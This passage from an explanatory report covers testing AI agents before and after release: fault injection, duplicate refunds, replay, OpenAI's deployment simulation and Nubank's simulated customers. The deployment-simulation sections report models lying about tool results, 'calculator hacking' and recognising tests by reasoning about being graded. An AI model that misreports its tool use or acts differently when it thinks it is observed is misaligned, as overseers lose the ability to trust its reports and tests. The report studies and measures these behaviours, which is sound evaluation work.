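Such tests are uncommon. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those tested security.

Random faults make it hard to compare two versions, because one may encounter fewer faults by chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, a 2026 study of automatic recovery, therefore uses reproducible fault schedules based on the task and the step, among other things. It sets the chance of a fault for each step, so longer tasks encounter more faults. With a 10% chance per tool call, an agent that makes five calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault.

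In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) measured how faults affect agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 bug reports and other discussions from 1,774 public tool projects. They then gave 25 tasks to two open models in three agent frameworks, with and without faults, totaling 1,350 runs. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them.

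The agents still finished about 93% of the runs with faults, so a test that counted only crashes and unfinished runs would have missed most of the damage. The larger model, gpt-oss-120B, lost at least as large a share of its score as gpt-oss-20B. This suggests the shop can't rely on a bigger model to cope with unreliable tools, although the study covered only one family of models.

The drop in score is larger than most products should expect. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, meaning they last until somebody repairs the tool, because people are more likely to report a lasting problem than a brief one. Part of the drop therefore comes from tasks that no agent could complete, because the only suitable tool never worked. When the refund agent meets such a fault, it should tell the customer and pass the case to an employee, and the grader should count that as a success.

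In 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, no fault occurred. In some of these runs, the agent answered without calling any tool. A test should therefore record whether its fault occurred, and the gate should ignore a pass if it didn't.

Agents handle faults that produce an error message better than faults that produce a believable wrong answer. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded real tool replies, then reran each agent with one reply changed. They tested five agents on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests with timeouts, error messages, refused permissions or changed formats. They passed only 95 of 200 when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing. In one scenario, the agents asked for India's current population and received the figure from the 2011 census. Three of the five reported it as current, although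 the reply included the year.

Timeouts and stale data also need different remedies. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate with timeouts from 30% to 100%, but no remedy that Mazumder and Lia tried raised its success rate with stale data above about 40%. Retrying a stale lookup returns the same old record. The shop would do better to read the order from the live database just before each refund.

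Bug reports describe far more crashes than silent failures. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, labelled 1,268 posts and code samples about faulty agents. Crashes made up 60.6% of the effects they recorded on the question site Stack Overflow and 47% on the code-hosting site GitHub, while silent failures made up 1.6% and 5.6%. A developer notices a crash at once but may never notice an outdated population figure. Mazumder and Lia wrote their own data scenarios, so their results don't show how often such faults occur either. A team that chose its fault tests only from past bug reports would probably test too few silent faults.

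### A refund paid twice

The most expensive timeout for the shop is one that occurs after a payment has gone through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes this pattern, in which a payment succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, so the software sends the payment again. The shop can test for it with a stand-in that keeps state, a simulated customer and one injected fault.

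The starting database contains two orders for one customer. Order 1042 is a pair of headphones that cost $40 and arrived 12 days ago, and order 1043 is a $25 phone case. Neither has been refunded. The test also fixes the date, so the headphones don't pass the 30-day limit when the shop runs the same test next month.

The simulated customer writes that the headphones are broken and asks for a refund. When the agent calls the refund tool, the stand-in payment service records the refund but withholds its reply until the call times out. The service answers all later calls normally.

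| Step | What reaches the agent | Refunds in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | A request about order 1042 | None |
| The agent looks up the order | $40, delivered 12 days ago | None |
| The agent calls the refund tool | A timeout | $40 |
| The agent calls the refund tool again | A confirmation of a $40 refund | $40 and $40 |
| The agent tells the customer that $40 is on its way | Thanks from the customer | $80 in total |

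At the end, code adds up the refunds for order 1042. The total should be $40 but is $80, so the test fails. The code also confirms that order 1043 has no refund.

Less thorough checks would pass this run. The conversation is polite, and the agent's statements all match the replies it received. The customer was entitled to a refund, each payment was below the $100 limit, and the database marks both as processed. A test using a fixed stand-in would also have missed the fault, because the stand-in keeps no record of the first payment.

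The usual fix is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. If the payment service receives a key it has already processed, it returns the original result and doesn't pay again. The refund tool has to create one key for each refund and reuse it on every retry, because the payment service would treat a retry with a new key as a new refund. The tool also shouldn't compute the key from all of the model's text, since the model may word the reason for the refund differently the second time.

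The shop needs a companion test in which the timeout comes before the payment. Otherwise a developer could pass the original test by telling the agent never to retry, and some customers would get no refund. The correct refund total is $40 in both tests. Trofimov and Novikov point out that reversing an action is also unsafe while its outcome is unknown. The refund agent could, for example, charge a customer $40 to cancel a refund that never happened.

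The agent may not retry in every run, so the shop has to repeat the test. A plain code test that sends the same refund twice would find the missing key every time, without running the model. The shop still needs the full test to see whether the agent waits, retries or asks for help, and what it tells the customer.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a test system for alerts and support tickets. It tested what happens when an action succeeds but its reply is late or lost, and the software sends the request again. Xu replayed saved model responses, so the results concern the software rather than the model's decisions. Three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The full version, which used keys and checked the outcome with the target system after a failure, never repeated it.

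The figure of 66 depends on the mix of actions tested and doesn't estimate how often duplicates occur in practice. All 66 trials that added an alert or updated a ticket produced a duplicate. None of the 34 trials that moved a case to a new status did, because the system checked the old status and rejected the repeated request. The shop's refund tool could similarly reject a refund request for any order that already has a refund, but that would also block a legitimate second refund on an order with several items.

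When Xu kept the keys but switched off the check that runs after a failure, the software still produced no duplicates but could no longer tell whether the action had succeeded. A refund agent built this way would pay only once but might tell the customer that the refund had failed. The protection also slowed the full version to about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, although this would matter less for a refund that takes a model several seconds to handle.

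The shop can't rely on a tool's description to know whether the tool handles repeated requests safely. MCP lets developers mark a tool as safe to repeat, but the mark is optional, nothing enforces it, and it doesn't supply a key. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 public tools. One publisher accounted for 45% of them, and 47.2% of the rest didn't have any safety marks.

### Replaying a recorded failure

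Suppose a real refund goes wrong and the shop repairs the tool. Running the agent again may not show whether the repair works, because the model may not repeat the dangerous request. Record-and-replay avoids this problem by reusing the model's original reply.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) applies the method to agents. Developers mark boundaries in a run, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers repeated crossings, so a test can refer to the second model call without affecting the first. Recording took 23 microseconds per crossing, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

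In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. The code between the boundaries runs again, but the model and the tools do not. This is a free way to check, for example, that a new version of that code still reads old replies correctly.

Full replay can't test a repaired tool. In one incident in Chronicle's benchmark, the amount of a refund came from the order's identifier. In the shop, a customer with order 1042 would receive $1,042. The developer repairs the refund tool by adding a $100 limit. Full replay doesn't run the repaired tool but returns the old recorded result, a successful refund of $1,042, so the test fails whether or not the tool has a limit.

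Cut-point replay runs some boundaries live and takes the rest from the recording. Here the recording supplies the first model call, which contains a request for $1,042. The repaired tool runs live and rejects that request. The model's next call also runs live, so the test covers what happens after the rejection. The live tool should be connected to a test database, because Chronicle doesn't stop it from making real payments.

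Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents:

- a refund based on an order identifier
- a payment in the wrong currency
- a share order that confused a sum of money with a number of shares
- an email to too many people
- a payment to a substituted account
- the deletion of a live file

In the share-order incident, the faulty tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked to sell about $1,000 worth. In all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit. The baseline, which replaced every boundary with its recording, failed all three versions in every incident.

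They then made 192 small, deliberate changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point tests detected 51 of the faulty versions. The baseline detected none because it never runs the tool. A hand-written test that asked the refund tool for $1,042 should also catch many of these faults, so the comparison doesn't show that Chronicle is better than ordinary tests of the tool. Chronicle's advantage is that the input comes from a real run, so nobody has to reconstruct it.

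No test built from the six recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 undetected changes. These changes either affected code that the recorded input never reached or left the tool's decision on that input unchanged. For example, if someone raised the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, the tool would still reject the $1,042 refund in the recording, and the replay would pass. The quick check that tries to refund $101 would catch the mistake. The other 31 changes affected details such as a status label, which the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected changes allowed the recorded harmful action again.

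The evidence comes from a small benchmark for which Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Each incident has only three steps, with no loops or retries. They also simulated the models with code that always gives the same reply. Full replay matched the recording all 20 times, but the experiment doesn't show how stable a cut-point test would be if a real model made the live calls.

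Like any old trace, a recording can't show how a new system prompt or model will behave. Chronicle raises an error if new code crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before, but not if the same crossings happen in a different order. It also can't yet reproduce an error that a recorded tool raised, so the shop would still need a stand-in to inject the refund timeout.

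## How well do simulated tests predict behaviour after release?

Stand-ins and recordings let the shop test its refund agent without issuing real refunds, but a good result is useful only if the agent treats real customers the same way after release. A team can check this by recording the simulated test's prediction before release and measuring the same behaviour in real use afterwards. OpenAI has done this for several ChatGPT models. Nubank has compared simulated and real conversations for an agent that helps customers with their bank cards.

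### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation tests a new version of an agent on customers' messages from real conversations. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations from last month. The shop cuts each one off after a randomly chosen customer message and has the new version write the next reply. If 30 of the 10,000 replies promise a refund that the rules forbid, the shop forecasts that 0.3% of replies will do so after release.

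Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's version in five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message, without identifying details, and drops the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the live product.
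3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates with the forecasts.

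The graders have to stay the same from step 4 to step 5, as in any comparison between versions.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its 20 categories are 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, such as lying about what a tool returned. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts and chats with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

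The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results therefore don't come from forecasts made entirely before release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

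OpenAI compared simulation with two simpler ways to forecast behaviour. The first is to use the change in a model's score on "challenging prompts", which are past conversations that made earlier models misbehave. The second is to predict that each behaviour will remain as common as it was with the previous model.

Simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Only 13 cases involved a kind of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if they were equally good. Three of those five cases concerned extremist content, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures in any model and so predicted no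 change. Over all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
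| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was most accurate for lying about tools (first row), which became about three times as common, and the forecast of the new rate was almost exact. It was least accurate for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been a closer estimate.

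Across all three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that gets the common ones and the rare ones roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

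The formal test gave a similar result. Simulation had a smaller error than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was no smaller. Its error was smaller for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. However, a team can't know which behaviours will change a lot until after release, and the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

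Simulation also had a lower average error than rates estimated from the challenging prompts, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. OpenAI reached that figure after correcting an error it found once it knew the outcome, so Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts filed in March, before the release, were not significantly more accurate than those from either simpler method.

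There is little evidence on how well the audit in step 3 finds new faults. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. OpenAI later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, but this is a single case and the fault was fairly common. The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, so that release did not test whether simulation could reveal another unknown fault.

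### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations have changed since the team collected them. OpenAI separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 again on GPT-5.4's own real conversations. This rerun has the right conversations, so any gap between its rate and the real rate comes from the environment. The full error is then a product:

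forecast / real rate = (forecast / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / real rate).

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 40 of 100,000 real replies, the rerun gives 20 and the forecast was 10. The older conversations halved the rate and the test environment halved it again, so the forecast was too low by a factor of four. If the older conversations had doubled the rate, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have matched the real rate, even though the simulation was poor.

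In OpenAI's data, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users. OpenAI has since addressed this difference.

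Even with perfect test software, the rate of a behaviour can change while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's life than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI edited the system prompt during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. This finding suggests using the most recent conversations for tests. It also means that a single forecast can be right for one week and wrong for the next.

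OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the simulation pipeline experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median error from the environment of a factor of 1.2. OpenAI had also begun to simulate both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol and compare the results, so that an error affecting both equally would cancel out.

That comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content as before. The statistically significant changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI accepted a 10% false-alarm rate for each category and did not correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

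OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the pipeline too much. The shop could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old simulation and its graders until it has compared their forecasts with real results.

### Whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If every simulated customer has the same surname and every price is a round number, the refund agent might recognise the test and follow the refund rules more carefully than it would with real customers. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had already affected the results of alignment tests.

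Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by having a second copy of GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and judge whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It usually recognised the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

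The detector shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to, but not that it thinks about this while working, so OpenAI also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that someone might be testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might oversee or grade it in 62% to 76% of runs in the same two groups and in 0.12% of real conversations.

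Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the detector flagged 5.1% of them as tests and that all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. This is partly because everything in a simulated conversation except the last reply is real. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice a change in style, which this experiment did not test.

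### Simulated tools and public conversations

Programming agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Testing an unreleased model with live tools could cause the harm that OpenAI wants to predict, so OpenAI had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' replies. The test used about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model.

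To check the imitation, OpenAI showed a grader the real ending of a task next to a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the grader chose the simulated ending in only 11.6% of cases. OpenAI then gave the imitating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, including what the tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past calls to the tools and their replies
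- read-only access to network services

With all four, the grader chose the simulated ending in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% it would get by guessing.

The grader was built on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still detect a difference. The agents' behaviour is better evidence of realism. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

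The simulation is least reliable for the versions whose behaviour changes the most, because the record of the original task helps less when the new model works differently from the old one. In the shop example, the imitating model could copy the recorded reply whenever the new agent looked up the same order. But if the new agent checked the parcel's location and the old one never did, the imitating model would have to invent the answer.

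OpenAI has since made such simulations part of its releases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card still lists evaluation awareness as a limit on its alignment results.

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations, so the company also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The three newer models each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

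Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When OpenAI hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. An outside auditor could use this method to find out which faults are common, but not to measure a small regression. The method would help the shop even less, because WildChat contains no conversations in which customers ask the shop's agent for refunds.

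### Nubank's simulated customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank tests two support agents in Brazil by simulating whole conversations. Card Delivery answered questions about cards in the post, and its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card problems.

A program called Snowglobe reads a description of the agent and its tools, then generates simulated customers with different problems and writing styles. It also imitates the tools' replies, but without using a database.

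Nubank uses the simulation to screen new versions. The team first states what it expects a change to improve and sets a pass rule. It then runs the current and new versions with the same simulator settings. Versions that pass can go on to a live A/B test.

To see whether simulated results matched real ones, Nubank compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four released versions of Card Delivery, using the same five graders. It also built a simpler simulator by directly prompting one language model to play the customer and another to imitate the tools. The table shows the average failure rate across the graders.

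| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but put versions 1 and 3 in the wrong order. Its results had a correlation of 0.74 with the real results, compared with −0.09 for the simpler simulator.

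Four versions are too few to make this correlation strong evidence. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, four pairs would still produce a positive correlation of at least 0.74 about 13% of the time. The large number of conversations makes each version's score more precise but doesn't add any versions. Snowglobe's advantage comes mostly from version 4. Averaged over all four versions, both simulators' estimates of the real failure rate were off by between five and six percentage points.

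The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. They sent a median of six messages, while real customers sent three, and a quarter of the simulated conversations ended only when they reached a limit of eight messages. Nubank asked experts on its service to sort 100 conversations into real and simulated, without seeing the tool calls. Half were real. The experts correctly identified 35 of the 50 simulated conversations and 42 of the 50 real ones.

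In simulation, the fifth version of Card Management passed customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, down from 22.4% for the first version. Nubank then tested Card Management against Card Delivery with real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, and a satisfaction score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) rose by 36.69 points.

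These gains come from replacing one whole agent with another. Card Management had different instructions and covered more kinds of request, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from simulation. A live test of Card Management's first version against its fifth would have come closer to measuring that.

Nubank later used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of open models, and chose Qwen3.5. In the simulation, Qwen3.5 failed to look up the required information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. Nubank improved the instructions before the live test. With real customers, Qwen3.5 raised the share of sessions completed without a human by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

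This second test is better evidence for the screening method, because Nubank changed less of the agent and used simulation to guide the choice. But it covers only one candidate. The published live tests include only versions that passed the screen, so they can't show how often simulation leads to rejecting a version that real customers would have preferred.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development became 4.8 times faster, from 21.2 days per version for Card Delivery to 4.4 for Card Management. But the team started Card Management with Card Delivery's instructions and tools, so it would probably have worked faster anyway. The faults that the simulation exposed are more direct evidence of its usefulness. Some tool calls failed, and a server set-up lacked the code for reading the model's tool requests. A benchmark that doesn't use tools would have missed both.

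Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the others work for Nubank. Both companies benefit from a favourable result.

### Independent tests of simulated customers

Researchers without a product to evaluate have found larger problems with simulated tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer, using 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark for support agents. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

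Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than human customers did, because they were easier to help. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give their details at the start. When something went wrong, they tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

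This could hide the regression in the shop's first example, where a new instruction stops the agent from asking which pair of headphones the customer means. If a simulated customer gives the order number in the first message, the agent doesn't need to ask. The edited agent would pass the test, then refund the wrong order when a real customer wrote only "headphones broken, want money back".

Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how realistically it simulates a customer, except among OpenAI's GPT models. They also gave GPT-5-mini a prompt that described the differences they had found between simulated customers and people, and told it to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

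The choice of model for the simulated customer can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that upgraded its simulated customer and its agent in the same week could mistake the effect of the new customer model for an improvement in the agent.

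The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of these differences arises because the researchers chose the tasks based on only five runs each with simulated customers. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

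Simulated customers also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An average over simulated customers would not have shown that the agent served one group worse.

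The evidence is more favourable for some other uses. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) studied 909 conversations in which people used an AI assistant for maths tutoring or writing documents. When simulated users were given a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Neither task resembles a refund request, where the outcome depends on tools and company rules.

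The people in τ-bench studies were also playing a role and had no money at stake. Their judgement is also not always a better measure than code. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's code had marked as failures. Some of those tasks have faulty answer keys, but a customer can also be satisfied with a wrong result, such as receiving the same $40 refund twice.

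Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. The shop could have its support staff play customers in 50 conversations with each of the two best versions. That would be enough to detect a large error in the simulation, but not a difference of a few points between the versions.

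### What both methods miss

| | Deployment simulation | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of customers' messages | Real past conversations | A language model with a goal and a profile |
| Part that the new version handles | One reply | The whole conversation |
| What the team needs first | Many recent conversations and permission to use them | A description of the agent and its tools |
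| Best use | Estimating how often a behaviour will occur | Comparing versions in long conversations |
| Main source of error | Differences between the test environment and the live product | Customers who are too helpful and write too much |

The shop could use deployment simulation to forecast how often a new version will promise a forbidden refund. The shop needs simulated customers to find out whether customers can still get a refund when the agent asks more questions, because old conversations don't include answers to those questions.

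Both methods miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Simulated customers can produce rare situations more often, but only those that a person thinks to include or the simulator generates. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate afterwards. They also still recommend tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

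New capabilities cause a different problem because they change what people ask for. Suppose the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses. Last month's conversations contain few such requests, since customers had learned that the agent would refuse. A forecast based on them could miss people who use the agent to redirect other customers' parcels. Simulated customers could make the new requests, but the shop would have to guess how common each kind of request will be.

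Neither method tests the real systems behind the tools. Nubank's simulation leaves out delays, stored data and the effects of actions, and OpenAI's chat forecasts used an environment that did not always match production. A simulation that never includes a missing payment confirmation, for example, would not expose the risk of refunding a customer twice.

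## How does a new version meet real users gradually?

Simulated tests can't fully reproduce a product's customers, stored data and busy servers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, warns that even a fully automated pipeline won't detect every defect before the new version receives real traffic. In Google's experience, new program versions and configuration changes trigger most incidents. Companies therefore often release a change in steps, and the first step may not expose any users to it.

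| Method | Who gets the new version | What the team compares | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Both versions' outputs on the same live messages | Where decisions, delays and crashes differ, but not how customers react |
| Canary release | A small share of users | The canary group and a group on the old version | Whether the new version does obvious harm |
| A/B test | A large random group, often half of users | Results for the two groups | Which version works better for users |
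| Feature switch | Anyone for whom the team turns the feature on | The same software with the feature on and off | What one feature does |
| Rollback | Nobody, once it is complete | Measures before and after the return to the old version | Whether the problem goes away |

### Shadow runs

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company does shadow runs for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. The automatic version of these runs checks whether the new model's predictions have drifted from the old one's, and teams with complicated business rules can write their own checks.

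Shadow runs suit software that only predicts or labels. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a filter that guards language models against attacks and typically has a production version and a shadow version running at all times. If the online shop tested a new filter this way, it could count the honest messages the filter would have blocked before letting it affect any conversation.

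An agent is harder to shadow because its actions have real effects. If both versions of the refund agent could use the live refund tool, a customer owed $40 might receive $80. The new version can safely look up orders, but the pipeline has to intercept every call that would change something outside the test, such as a refund, an email or an edit to an address. The agent still needs a reply to continue, so the pipeline returns a fake one, such as "refund issued".

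From that point the shadow run can differ from a real one. If the new version checks the order again after receiving the invented confirmation, it will find no refund in the live database and may try to pay a second time. The old version can also interfere by paying first, in which case the new version finds the existing refund and refuses a request it would otherwise have granted. Giving the shadow run its own copy of the order record would solve both problems, but the tools would then be partly simulated.

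The customer's messages are harder to fix, because the customer is replying to the old version. If the two versions diverge at 20% of turns, only about 33% of conversations (0.8⁵) are still on the same course after five turns. The shop can restart the new version from the real conversation at every turn and compare only its next reply or tool call, but it then learns little about how whole conversations would end with the new version.

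Shared systems can also distort the timing. In Google's example, two versions share a cache, a temporary store of recent results. One version's request fills the cache, and the other then looks faster than it would alone. Running both versions on every message also roughly doubles the bill for the model, so the shop may prefer to shadow only a sample of messages.

### Canary releases, A/B tests and feature switches

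A canary release limits the damage from a fault by exposing only some users to the new version. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but it gets only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers need a separate chart for each version because the fault would be harder to see in a chart of the whole service.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, which describes the company's own experimentation product, treats the canary as a first phase lasting from a few hours to a day. This phase can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but finer comparisons have to wait for later stages, at 10% and 50% of users. A/B tests work at this larger scale, and teams generally run them to decide which of two working versions is better.

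Cursor, which makes a programming tool, A/B tests its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company trains Composer on users' reactions and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. Each update must first pass Cursor's evaluations. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The account doesn't give group sizes or margins of error. The results also share the weakness of OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, because Cursor trains the model on similar reactions.

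Other companies can now buy tools for such tests. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a monitoring product that compares versions of an agent on production traffic.

With a feature switch, also called a feature flag, the shop could install code for voucher refunds switched off, then turn it on for 1% of customers. If something goes wrong, the shop turns the feature off and leaves the rest of the release in place, as *Implement change* explains, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. Changing a switch can still cause as much harm as releasing new code. In comments to a US standards agency, AWS (2021) describes sending switch changes through their own pipeline, with the same gradual release and automatic rollback it uses for code.

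### Automated canary analysis

At companies that release many times a day, people can't watch every canary. Spinnaker, an open-source delivery system built by Netflix and Google, can make the comparison automatically. Its documentation and the practices of other companies suggest the following procedure:

1. **Match the groups.** Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* advises against comparing the canary with the servers already in production. The team should start a second group of the same size at the same time, with the old version and the same kind of traffic. Otherwise the new version may look slow only because its caches are still empty.
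2. **Choose a few measures.** Google recommends ranking measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, then keeping perhaps a dozen at most. With more, false alarms become frequent and engineers begin to ignore them.
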